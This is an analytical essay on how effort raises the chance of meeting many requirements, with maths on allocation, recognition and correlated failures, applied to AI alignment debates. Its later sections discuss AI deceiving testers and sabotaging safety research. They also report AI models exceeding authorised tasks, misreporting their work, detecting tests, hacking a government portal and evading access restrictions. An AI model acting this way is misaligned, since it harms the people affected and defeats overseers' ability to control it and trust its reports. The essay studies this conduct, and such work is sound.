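| 60 units | 48.8% | 60.0% |
| 80 units | 49.8% | 83.1% |

With 20 units, the charity does almost twelve times better by betting on one party than by splitting the units evenly between the two campaigns. Ten units each would leave both campaigns on the flat part of the curve. Spending all 20 on one campaign gives it a 23.4% chance, which halves to 11.7% because the other party may win. With 80 units, an even split is better. The first 40 units give one campaign an 83.1% chance, and another 40 would add at most 17 points to that, but would raise the other campaign's chance from zero to 83.1%. The two plans do equally well at about 53 units.

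A small organisation and a large one could therefore share the same beliefs and still be right to follow opposite strategies. The small one should also consider what others are doing, since a modest grant raises the chance of success more in a campaign that already has 20 units than in one that has none.

### The dispute over position on the curve

Following this advice requires some idea of where a project is on the curve, and people who work on AI risk disagree about that. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that humanity had almost no chance of surviving the development of advanced AI. He placed humanity at the bottom of an S-shaped success curve, where even doubling the chance of survival would leave it close to zero. People who judge their work by the change in that chance may then see no reason to continue. He proposed that they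 measure progress in log-odds instead.

The odds of success are S/(1 − S), so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Log-odds are the logarithm of this ratio, and with base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. On a logistic curve with a turning point at m,

$$\ln\frac{S}{1-S} = k(x-m),$$

so every unit of effort adds the same amount, k, wherever the project stands. That makes log-odds useful to people who disagree about the overall risk. If a discovery doubles the odds, someone who began at 2% moves to 3.9%, and someone who began at 60% moves to 75%. They disagree about whether the chance rose by 2 points or 15, but can agree that the discovery was worth one bit.

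However, the overall chance of meeting many requirements does not follow a logistic curve. In the ten-requirement project, the second, third, fourth and fifth blocks of ten units add 22.3, 36.6, 23.1 and 10.3 percentage points to the chance of success. In log-odds, they add 4.9, 2.3, 1.7 and 1.5 bits (own calculation). The second block therefore ranks far above the third in bits, although the third raises the chance of success most. Measuring progress in log-odds corrects for how discouraging early work looks, but it can overcorrect when every requirement must be met.

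Log-odds are also a poor final goal. Suppose one plan gives a 4% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give a 1% or a 9% chance. The second gives 5% overall, so anyone who simply wants to survive should choose it. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only 3.1%, so someone maximising log-odds would choose the first (own calculation). Defenders of the measure compare it to a gambler's habit of betting a fraction of the money at hand, which makes sense while the gambler expects many more bets. Similarly, log-odds are a guide for the short run, while the probability of survival remains the long-run aim. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed nearer 50%, because effort matters most where the curve is steep.

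Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disagreed that humanity was stuck at the bottom. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He argued that AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to make safe, that fairly simple checks might work, and that such systems could then help with the harder problems. He called parts of this picture vague, and thought each of the main objections was plausible but less than 50% likely to be right.

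The disagreement affects what people should work on. Someone who thinks only a miracle can help will try to buy time and find people with brilliant new ideas. Karnofsky thought many ordinary improvements, including better security, safety standards and relations with regulators, could each raise the odds. But his argument does not show where the turning point is. For ten requirements solved by repeated attempts, a 10% chance of success is on the convex part of the curve. It is just short of the turning point if the requirements' difficulties are heavy-tailed with a = 1.

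Cotton-Barratt argued that safety researchers should focus on scenarios in which AI advances suddenly, because less safety work would happen in them and extra work would count for more. A reader asked whether that depended on where each scenario stood on an S-shaped curve of the chance of success against effort. Cotton-Barratt replied that it did, but only modestly, because nobody had strong evidence about how hard the problem was. Given that uncertainty, he found the S-shape plausible only if the horizontal axis showed effort on a logarithmic scale, in which case extra effort would probably do more on the left of the curve than in the middle.

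For example, suppose the chance of success is S = x/(x + 100), where x is effort. Plotted against the logarithm of x, this is a symmetrical S-shaped curve that reaches 50% at 100 units. Plotted against x itself, the curve is steepest at the start. The first unit adds about one percentage point, while a unit added at the 50% mark adds about a quarter of a point (own calculation). Effort can therefore be most productive where the curve looks flat at the bottom of a logarithmic plot.

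Cotton-Barratt's point applies to uncertainty about the problem as a whole. If ten independent requirements each followed this curve, the overall chance of success, S, would be the tenth power of x/(x + 100). It would stay convex until effort reached 450 units on each requirement, when S would be 13.4% (own calculation). A pessimist with a long list of separate requirements, like the one the AI researcher Nate Soares drew up, can therefore be very unsure how difficult each one is and still expect early effort to add little to the overall chance.

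Effort at the apparent bottom of the curve is also worth more when people are unsure where they are on it. If someone sees a 90% chance that a unit of effort adds 0.01 points and a 10% chance that they are on the steep part, where it adds 3.7, the expected gain is 0.38 points, almost all of it from the unlikely case (own calculation). Yudkowsky warned against a corrupted form of this reasoning, in which people act as if the convenient case were true and then do the same for the next unwelcome fact. After three such assumptions, each with an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance that their plan fits the real situation is one in a thousand.

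### Dividing effort among requirements

Within one project, effort has to be shared among the requirements. If requirement i receives effort $x_i$, the overall chance is the product of the separate chances $p_i(x_i)$. Differentiating with respect to the effort on one of them gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = S \times \frac{p_i'}{p_i}.$$

S is the same for every requirement, so the next unit of effort should go where p′/p, the proportional rise in a requirement's chance, is largest. Suppose there are two requirements, and a unit of work would raise either the first one's chance from 90% to 92% or the second one's from 30% to 31%. The first gain is twice as large in points, but the second is larger in proportion, 3.3% against 2.2%. Overall success would rise from 27% to 27.6% with the first option and to 27.9% with the second (own calculation).

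For repeated attempts, p′/p equals $k/(e^{kx}-1)$, which falls as effort accumulates. If the requirements are identical, each new unit of effort should therefore go to the one that has received the least, so equal shares are best. This holds even on the convex part of the success curve. The charity with 20 units should put them all into one campaign but spread them evenly over its ten requirements, because the campaign fails if any requirement is neglected.

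A harder requirement should get more effort, but usually not so much that it becomes as likely to be met as the others. Suppose six units of effort are divided between two requirements, one with k = 1 and a harder one with k = 0.5. Putting three units into each gives a 73.8% chance of meeting both. Putting two into the easier and four into the harder makes them equally likely to be met and raises the chance of meeting both to 74.8%. The best division is about 2.4 units for the easier and 3.6 for the harder, which gives 75.9% (own calculation).

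The rule can favour work that seems to be making little progress. For a logistic requirement, p′/p equals k(1 − p), which is largest at the start, when p is barely rising. Raising p from only 1% to 2% doubles the chance of overall success. The rule fails when effort has no effect until it reaches some minimum, such as the price of a machine. Then p′ is zero until the machine is paid for, so planners have to compare whole purchases.

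### The theorem for linear returns

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out the best way to divide a budget T among several independent risks in one simple case. Humanity must survive all the risks, and the budget is too small to remove any of them completely. Spending $v_i$ on risk i raises the chance of surviving it from $s_i$ to $s_i + a_i v_i$, where the slope $a_i$ is the risk's *addressability*.

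In this case p′/p is

$$\frac{a_i}{s_i + a_i v_i} = \frac{1}{s_i/a_i + v_i},$$

so the best place for the next dollar is the risk with the smallest value of $s_i/a_i + v_i$. Elga and colleagues call the ratio $c_i = s_i/a_i$ the *complacency* of a risk. It equals the spending that would double the chance of surviving that risk, if the straight line continued that far. The solution resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. Money goes first to the risk with the lowest complacency, until its total of complacency plus spending has risen to the level of the next lowest, and after that to both equally, until they reach the third.

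If the risks are in order of complacency and the money reaches the first m of them, each receives

$$v_i = \frac{T}{m} + (\bar{c} - c_i),$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average complacency of those m risks. The rest receive nothing. To find m, the decision-maker takes the largest number of risks for which this formula still gives the last one a positive amount.

Suppose there are two risks, with baseline survival chances of 20% and 60%. Spending the whole budget on one risk would raise the first chance by 20 points or the second by 30. Their complacencies are therefore 20/20 = 1 budget and 60/30 = 2 budgets, so money should go to the first risk until its complacency matches the second's. That takes exactly one budget, so the first risk should receive all the money (own calculation).

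| Division of the budget | First risk | Second risk | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| All to the first | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Even split | 30% | 75% | 22.5% |
| All to the second | 20% | 90% | 18% |

Someone who looked only at percentage points per dollar would choose the second risk and get the worst result of the three. If the budget were 20% larger, the split that follows from the theorem would be 1.1 times the original budget for the first risk and 0.1 times for the second, for a survival chance of 26.5%. Elga and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which raising one survival chance from 4% to 9% is better than raising another from 40% to 80%. The first change results in an overall survival chance of 9% × 40% = 3.6%, and the second in 4% × 80% = 3.2%.

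Straight-line returns are unrealistic in most cases, because later spending usually achieves less. The theorem can be adapted to diminishing returns, and the p′/p rule already allows for them.

### When every risk is small

The low baseline in these examples matters. When people discussed the paper online, one reader pointed out that the three survival chances in its main illustration multiply to less than 0.1%, whereas the real risks of human extinction in the near future are probably all small. With two risks $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance of survival is

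$$(1-r_1)(1-r_2) = 1 - r_1 - r_2 + r_1r_2.$$

If both risks are small, the last term is negligible, and reducing either risk by one percentage point adds about one point to the chance of survival. *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* gives a familiar example of this approximation, adding up micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. Elga agreed that the multiplicative effect makes very little difference when the risks are small, and noted that Toby Ord says the same in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk.

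Elga also calculated the effect in less extreme cases. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than an equal improvement to the second. If they are 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. Differences in cost-effectiveness can easily outweigh these advantages. If every risk is below 10%, a project that removes twice as many percentage points of risk per dollar as another is always the better choice.

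Even when overall success is unlikely, effort can sometimes be ranked as if the chances of meeting each requirement were added rather than multiplied. For example, a hundred independent requirements with a 97% chance each give an overall chance, S, of only 4.8%. Because the requirements have equal chances, the next unit of effort still does the most good wherever it gains the most percentage points. Adding the chances would overstate the gain, however, because raising one requirement's chance by one point raises S by only about 0.05 points (own calculation).

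### How people judge the whole

To decide how much to spend in total, people need a reasonable estimate of S, and they tend to overestimate it. *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) used bets on marbles to show that people's estimates stay too close to the chance of a single part. In the ten-requirement project, after 20 units of effort, each part has an 86.5% chance of success and the whole has 23.4%. Someone whose estimate of S is too close to 86.5% might think the work is nearly finished and stop when more effort would still raise S quickly.

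In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) looked for the source of overconfidence by varying whether events were repetitive or unique, whether they had causal links, and whether people answered in percentages or in chances. The results suggested that people use different strategies in different situations, so a single correction is unlikely to work in every situation.

### Too little for the weakest link

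Elga and colleagues tested whether people divide money as their theorem recommends. In the first experiment, they recruited 1,199 Americans online and kept the 783 who completed it and passed an attention check. Each participant played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, and divided a hypothetical $100 million among three risks. For each risk, they saw the probability of disaster and how far the full budget would reduce it. Each person solved six of 120 problems, which were chosen so that the best answers covered the whole range of possible divisions.

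People spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness with entropy, which is 0 when one risk receives everything and 1.10 when all three receive the same. The best answers had an average entropy of 0.83, and the participants' answers averaged 1.03. A division of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80, and one of 50%, 25% and 25% has 1.04 (own calculation). Some of the difference may come from averaging, if the participants' figure was calculated from the mean answer to each problem. When two people each put all the money on a different risk, the mean of their answers is an even split between those two risks.

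Participants gave more to risks that money could reduce easily. They paid less attention to the baseline chance of survival, and gave too little to the risks where it was lowest. The researchers also fitted a simple formula that gives a risk more money if it is more addressable, meaning easier to reduce with money, and less if survival is already likely. Weights of 2.39 for addressability and 0.97 for baseline survival best described people's answers, while matching the best answers took weights of 2.98 and 3.63. People therefore gave addressability most of the weight it deserved, and baseline survival about a quarter.

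A second experiment tested whether the wording had caused people's poor answers. One group, with 797 people after exclusions, read about chances of avoiding disaster instead of chances of disaster. Another group, with 492, also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance. Ranking the risks by that factor puts them in the right order of priority, but people did no better. The two groups' answers correlated strongly with those in the first experiment, at 0.83 and 0.90. Their correlation with the best answers was 0.52 in both groups, compared with 0.74 in the first experiment. The multiplying factor seems to have confused many people, since 59% of the group that saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the other groups.

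The evidence that the new wordings failed comes from the correlations and the fitted weights. The paper also compares the average share given to a risk under each wording and finds no difference (p = 1.00). This test adds nothing, because the three shares always add up to 100% and so their average is one third whatever people do.

### Too much for the weakest link

Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, report what looks like the opposite mistake. In nine experiments with 3,653 people, participants needed two independent events to happen and could improve the chance of one. If the chances are 20% and 40%, raising the first by 15 percentage points or the second by 30 gives the same overall chance, 14%. Most participants preferred to improve the less likely event, which the researchers call the weaker link, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the larger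 increase.

In the first study, 252 people could win a bonus of up to a dollar, and could improve their chances by repeatedly typing "ab" on a keyboard. They agreed to type in 59% of cases when it would improve the weaker link, and in 49% when it would improve the stronger link by an equally valuable amount. In the second study, with 248 people, the stronger-link improvement was one to four points larger, which made it more valuable, but people were still 5 to 9 points less likely to work for it. In the third, 240 people saw how much each improvement would change their overall chance of winning, and the preference for improving the weaker link shrank to about 5 points.

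When 229 people had to accept a cut, 59% showed the same preference by choosing to reduce the stronger link. In a study of managers, a company needed both sensors and navigation software for a self-driving car, and 87% chose to help the team that was less likely to finish. That sample was small, with only 67 managers kept out of 110. The researchers had planned for 200 but stopped early because the results were already clear.

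Three further experiments examined the reasons. People judged that improving the weaker link would raise the overall chance more than an equally valuable improvement to the stronger one, and some still preferred it after learning that both would help equally. They were also more sensitive to the size of an improvement to the weaker link. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the worst obstacle attracts attention and worry, and that people judge a plan mainly by what it does about that obstacle. In *Why Managers May Forgo Small Wins*, an article from Tuck, the business school where two of the authors teach, Feiler says people are right that a point is worth more on the weaker link, but "use that logic like a sledgehammer".

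### Why the two results differ

The two papers measured different things. Lewis and colleagues usually offered improvements of equal value, so any consistent preference counted as a bias. Elga and colleagues let people divide a budget, and the best answer often gave most of it to one risk. In the example with baselines of 20% and 60%, the first risk should receive the whole budget, so someone who gave it 65% would be favouring the weakest link but still giving it too little. The same person could easily choose the weaker link when forced to pick one of two equal improvements.

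Being able to divide a budget also encourages people to give something to everyone. Elga and colleagues connect their result to earlier research on investors, who tend to split their savings evenly among whatever funds they are offered. In most of the worst-first experiments, people could not split anything. They decided whether to work for an improvement, or they chose between two.

The size of the improvements probably mattered as well. In the fourth study by Lewis and colleagues, people were less inclined to help the weaker link when the improvement to the other link was many times larger in points. The existential-risk problems used random numbers between 1% and 99%, so they could include such lopsided choices. Some participants may also have ignored the multiplication. Among the people whom Lewis and colleagues excluded for inattention or misunderstanding, the preference often reversed,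 and they tended to choose the larger number of points. Elga and colleagues also used an attention check, but they may have excluded fewer of these people.

Nobody has tested these explanations directly. One test would be to ask people to split a budget between two risks with equal complacency. Suppose the chances of solving them start at 20% and 40%, and spending the whole budget on one would raise its chance by 15 or 30 points, respectively. The best plan is then an even split, which gives a 15.1% chance of solving both (own calculation). People who follow the worst-first heuristic should give more than half to the risk that starts at 20%, and people who chase percentage points should give more than half to the one that starts at 40%.

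People may choose better when they compare complete options instead of separate improvements. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with how far it would reduce the overall risk, so that nobody has to compare the risks one by one. They did not test this, but the fourth worst-first study tested something similar. In it, 840 people chose either between two improvements or between the two complete lotteries that would result. In the first group, 64% favoured improving the weaker link, while the second group split evenly. A label with the overall chance may not be enough by itself, because people who saw one in the third study still favoured the weaker link.

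## Whether solved problems can be recognised

The success curves so far are for people who divide their effort in advance and never move it, which makes sense if they cannot tell which problems they have solved. If they can tell, they can leave each problem as soon as they solve it, so they need much less effort to solve them all. Suppose three problems turn out to take 1, 2 and 6 units of effort. People who can tell when a problem is solved need 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 units, while those who cannot must give every problem as much as the hardest one takes, which is 3 × 6 = 18 units.

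### Blind and observed effort

Take ten independent problems, each with an exponentially distributed difficulty that averages one unit. This is the earlier case of repeated attempts with k = 1. If effort is blind, each problem gets a tenth of the total effort X, and

$$S = \left(1 - e^{-X/10}\right)^{10}.$$

If effort is observed, people succeed when the ten difficulties add up to no more than X. The sum of n such difficulties follows a gamma distribution, which gives

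$$S = 1 - e^{-X}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{X^j}{j!}.$$

As long as problems remain, solutions arrive at random, at an average rate of one per unit of effort. If problems never ran out, the number of solutions in X units would follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that happen at a steady rate. The expression after the minus sign in the formula is the chance of getting fewer than n solutions.

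| Total effort | S with blind effort | S with observed effort |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 41.3% |
| 15 | 8.0% | 93.0% |
| 20 | 23.4% | 99.5% |
| 30 | 60.0% | over 99.9% |

With 20 units of blind effort, an average of 11.4 go to problems that people have already solved. The waste grows with the number of problems. With ten problems, an even chance of success takes 27 units of blind effort or 9.7 of observed effort. With a hundred problems, it takes 498 units of blind effort or about 100 of observed effort. The waste also grows if a few problems may be far harder than the rest. In the heavy-tailed case with a = 1, a 90% chance of solving all ten problems takes 95 units of blind effort on each, or 950 in total. Fewer than 200 units of observed effort would be enough, because usually only one problem needs close to 95 (own calculation).

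The observed curve is still S-shaped. Its slope is

$$S' = \frac{X^{n-1}e^{-X}}{(n-1)!},$$

which rises until X = n − 1 and falls after that. With ten problems the turning point is therefore at 9 units, where S is 41%. It is at 26% with two problems, 37% with five and 47% with a hundred (own calculation). The figure approaches 50% because the sum of many independent difficulties follows a nearly symmetrical bell curve, with its peak in the middle. The limit for blind effort was 37%, because success then depended on the single hardest problem.

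Early effort therefore still adds little to the chance of success. Five units solve five problems on average, but the chance of solving all ten is only 3.2%. Here, though, people can see the solved problems and revise their forecast. A team with 9 units starts with a 41% chance of solving all ten. If it has solved five after 3 units, that chance rises to 71% (own calculation).

### Partial and mistaken recognition

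Checking the results even once greatly raises the chance of success. Suppose a team spreads 10 units of effort evenly over the ten problems, checks which ones it has solved, and divides another 10 units equally among the rest. Its chance of success is 72.4%, compared with 23.4% if it never checks and 99.5% if it checks continuously (own calculation). The single check halfway through therefore gives almost two thirds of the benefit of continuous checking.

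Mistakes in checking can undo the benefit. Suppose half of all proposed solutions work, and a test passes all of those but also one in ten of the rest. Out of 100 proposals, 50 that work and 5 that don't will pass, so a solution that passes works 91% of the time. The chance that ten accepted solutions all work is 38.6%, and more effort cannot raise it if the team stops work on every problem whose solution passes. Blind effort never stops on any problem, so its chance of success exceeds 38.6% from about 24 units onward (own calculation). A team with a large budget and an imperfect test should therefore keep some effort on the problems it believes it has solved.

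### Requirements nobody has listed

People can recognise a solved problem only if they know that the problem exists. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The bomb's designers expected 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, and the unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers could not have corrected their forecast by working harder on the problems they already knew about.

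Suppose the number of unlisted requirements follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, and each is met with probability p, perhaps because work on a listed problem happens to cover it. If there are k of them, the chance of meeting them all is $p^k$. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!}\,p^k = e^{-m}e^{mp} = e^{-m(1-p)}.$$

m(1 − p) is the average number of unlisted requirements that go unmet. If people expect three unlisted requirements and have a 50% chance of meeting each, the average is 1.5 and the chance of meeting them all is 22.3%. If the unlisted requirements are independent of the listed ones, the overall chance of success is S multiplied by this figure. The team with 20 units of observed effort then has a 22.2% chance of success instead of 99.5%, and further work on its ten listed problems cannot raise this above 22.3%.

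Looking for missing requirements helps far more. If a search found half of them and the team could solve each one, p would rise from 50% to 75% and the multiplier from 22.3% to 47.2% (own calculation). In this example, the search more than doubles the chance of success, even though it can only reveal that the list is incomplete.

The multiplier depends on how the number of unlisted requirements is distributed, not only on its average. If each unlisted requirement has a 50% chance of being met, exactly three of them give a multiplier of 12.5%. An even chance of none or six also averages three but gives 50.8%, about four times as much, and almost all of that comes from the case where the list was complete (own calculation).

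Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many problems remain unnoticed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 20 faults in a system and another finds 15, with 10 faults on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all faults, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain (own calculation). The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see.

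Estimates of progress on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, face the same difficulty. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares alignment with steam-engine safety and the Apollo programme, and guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done. Such a figure depends on some idea of the whole task. The essay accepts that a vital precaution nobody has thought of may be missing, but considers this somewhat implausible because most safety work consists of many layers of ordinary precautions.

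### The first critical try

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI system so capable that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. People can gather information from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure at that point. He thought that with unlimited retries, humanity would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

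*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) supports the argument with two Mars missions. Engineers had designed the Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. The Mars Observer probe lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth would have exactly reproduced those months in weightlessness and vacuum. Yudkowsky accepts that the engineers had learned from earlier probes, but argues that they had not learned enough.

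He picked two missions that failed, but the James Webb telescope worked the first time. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, also points to the moon landing. He says people get such things right by first working in safer settings similar enough to teach them what they need. He thinks much of the worry about AI comes from the separate claim that no safer setting will be similar enough.

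Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, complained that Yudkowsky often conflated the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything about it beforehand. Christiano expected experiments to teach researchers a lot. Sam Marks argued that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch and study the behaviour. Others add that AI has improved in fairly small steps, so each generation of models lets researchers practise for the next. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the question is whether people will learn enough in time, and his critics mostly agree that this is a matter of degree.

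Suppose developers can observe their progress on seven of ten problems, while the other three give no feedback until the critical try. With 20 units of effort, they finish the seven and divide whatever is left equally among the three. Their chance of success is 94.1%, because feedback on the visible problems frees so much effort for the hidden ones. This assumes that a unit of effort is as effective on a hidden problem as on a visible one. If it is only a quarter as effective, the chance falls to 29.1% (own calculation). Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree that feedback is useful and that some problems won't provide it. They disagree about how many problems will stay hidden and how well people can prepare for them.

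Yudkowsky expects poor preparation because he thinks many problems will first appear in systems that are already dangerous. One such problem is an AI that behaves well in tests to deceive its developers. The tests would then be misleading, and people might stop working on problems they had not solved. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says a misaligned model too weak to take over could still sabotage safety research or help design a successor that shares its aims. The decisive failure could then come well before any system looked powerful enough to be dangerous.

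There may also be ways to avoid a critical try. Carlsmith recommends keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI system could ever take over. He thinks it is harder to rule out a takeover by many systems acting together, because people will probably rely on some AI systems to restrain others.

### The shelved model and the unnoticed breach

Two events at OpenAI in 2026 support different sides of this dispute. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also used external tools when that was unsafe.

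The decision supports the case for iteration. The tests exposed an unmet requirement before release, and the company gave up a planned launch because of it. As Marks expected, the deceptive behaviour also appeared while people could still catch it. But the decision doesn't show how many other failures the tests missed, and it is weak evidence about a future model that is better at hiding them.

Finding a fault is also easier than removing it. By November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of detecting when people were testing it. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, they don't show how far OpenAI had repaired the faults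 of the shelved model. But they suggest that honest reporting remained a problem and that future test results may be harder to trust.

The other event began in June, when an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, citing documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, and the agency took the portal offline five days later. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company started the review because of a more serious incident in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

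For almost two months, apparently nobody knew about the failure. Anyone who took the lack of reported breaches as evidence that OpenAI had its agents under control would have been wrong. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why the Australian side also missed the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, an OpenAI executive agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

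The breach was a non-critical try with late feedback, and people could still learn from it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, the government called the impact relatively minor, and both had time to respond. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, so the breach does not show that the safeguards on public models would have failed. The case would be much more worrying if a system could do irreversible harm in the weeks before anyone noticed.

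It also shows that recognition can be expensive, an expense the calculations above leave out. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for similar incidents, and had informed more than 100 organisations. Monitoring agents as they work can be much faster. Mint reports that in September a monitoring system raised an alert 15 minutes after an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That is much faster than two months, but the cases are not directly comparable. Any outside contact by the September agent was a clear warning sign because it was meant to work offline, whereas the portal agent was supposed to use the internet, so its break-in was harder to distinguish from ordinary research.

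Both kinds of checking work best on failures that somebody has thought of. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) summarises an OpenAI article from December, which says that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can learn to recognise the tests. OpenAI therefore also monitors real work and uses AI agents to search for new kinds of failure. It has given four outside organisations access to its systems, partly to find failures it had not anticipated, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If OpenAI already knew about most of the faults these organisations find, it probably knows about nearly all the faults that current methods can detect; if most are new, it has probably missed many more.

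## Requirements that succeed or fail together

If ten requirements are independent and each has a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is 34.9%. If they are not independent, that chance can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. Suppose each requirement fails in ten out of 100 attempts at the project. If all ten requirements fail in the same ten attempts, the other 90 attempts succeed. If no two requirements fail in the same attempt, the failures cover all 100 attempts and none succeeds.

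These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The upper limit is the chance of the least likely requirement, which S can never exceed. For the lower limit, note that requirement i fails with probability $1-p_i$. The chance that at least one requirement fails cannot be more than the sum of these probabilities, and it equals the sum only when no two failures ever happen together. Therefore

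$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\right) \;\le\; S \;\le\; \min(p_1,\ldots,p_n).$$

With ten requirements at 90% each, the lower limit on S is 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0. At 99% each, S must lie between 90% and 99%, so the risk of overall failure could be anything from 1% to 10%, a tenfold range.

In the 90% case, an attempt has one failed requirement on average, however the requirements are related. The relationship only affects how the failures bunch together. The risk of overall failure equals the average number of failures per attempt divided by the average number in an attempt that fails. The risk is therefore 1/10 if failures always come ten at a time, and failure is certain if they always come singly. If the requirements are independent, a failed attempt has about 1.54 failures on average, which gives the familiar risk of 65.1% (own calculation).

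### A common cause

Failures bunch together when requirements share a common cause, such as the quality of a project's management. Suppose management is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, each requirement has a 99% chance, and if it is bad, each has an 81% chance. The average is still 90%. Once the quality of management is settled, the requirements are independent, so

$$S = \frac{0.99^{10} + 0.81^{10}}{2} = \frac{0.904 + 0.122}{2} = 0.513.$$

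The chance of success is 51.3% instead of 34.9%, although no requirement has become more likely to be met on average. This is because $p^{10}$ is convex in p, so good management raises S by 55.6 points above the independent figure, while bad management lowers it by only 22.7. Uncertainty that all the requirements share raises the average chance of success for any number of requirements above one, since the second derivative of $p^n$, $n(n-1)p^{n-2}$, is then positive.

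A useful approximation for small amounts of shared uncertainty is

$$S \approx \bar{p}^{\,n}\left[1 + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\bar{p}^{\,2}}\right],$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average chance and σ is its standard deviation. In the example σ is 0.09, the bracket is 1 + 45 × 0.01 = 1.45, and S comes to 50.6%, close to the exact answer. The 45 is the number of pairs among ten requirements. Because pairs multiply quickly as a list grows, a dependence that hardly matters for two requirements can matter a great deal for ten.

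This dependence can also be very hard to notice. In the example, learning that one requirement succeeded raises the chance of another only from 90% to 90.9%. After nine successes, though, management is probably good, and the tenth requirement has a 96.5% chance (own calculation). Multiplying these rising chances, using the chain rule, also gives 51.3%. Using 90% at every step gives 34.9%, because it ignores what the earlier successes show about the later requirements. Nate Soares appeals to a similar shared cause, general competence, in his argument about AI.

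Finding a common cause corrects an estimate that was too low, but it doesn't improve the project. A badly managed project still has only a 12.2% chance of success.

### Working on the shared cause

Effort can improve the common cause as well as the separate requirements. If w is the chance that management is good, then S = 0.122 + 0.783w. Each extra percentage point of w therefore adds about 0.78 percentage points to S, even when w is low. Plotted against effort, S has the same shape as w.

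Suppose a team could work on ten separate problems by repeated attempts, with each problem taking one unit of effort to solve on average. Or it could look for a general method that takes ten units to find on average, the same as for all ten problems together. Once found, the method gives each problem an independent 99% chance of being solved. If the team doesn't find it, the project fails. The table compares the two plans, assuming the team divides its effort evenly among the separate problems and never reallocates it (own calculation).

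| Total effort | S from ten separate problems | S from one general method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 57.2% |
| 20 | 23.4% | 78.2% |
| 30 | 60.0% | 85.9% |
| 40 | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 93.5% | 89.8% |

The ten requirements now behave like one, so the right-hand curve has no flat start and is concave throughout. It can never rise above 90.4%, because the method sometimes fails on an individual requirement. A team with a large budget would have to deal with those failures separately. The general method also loses most of its advantage if people solving the problems separately can see which ones they have solved and move on to the others. It then gives the better chance of success only up to about ten units of effort.

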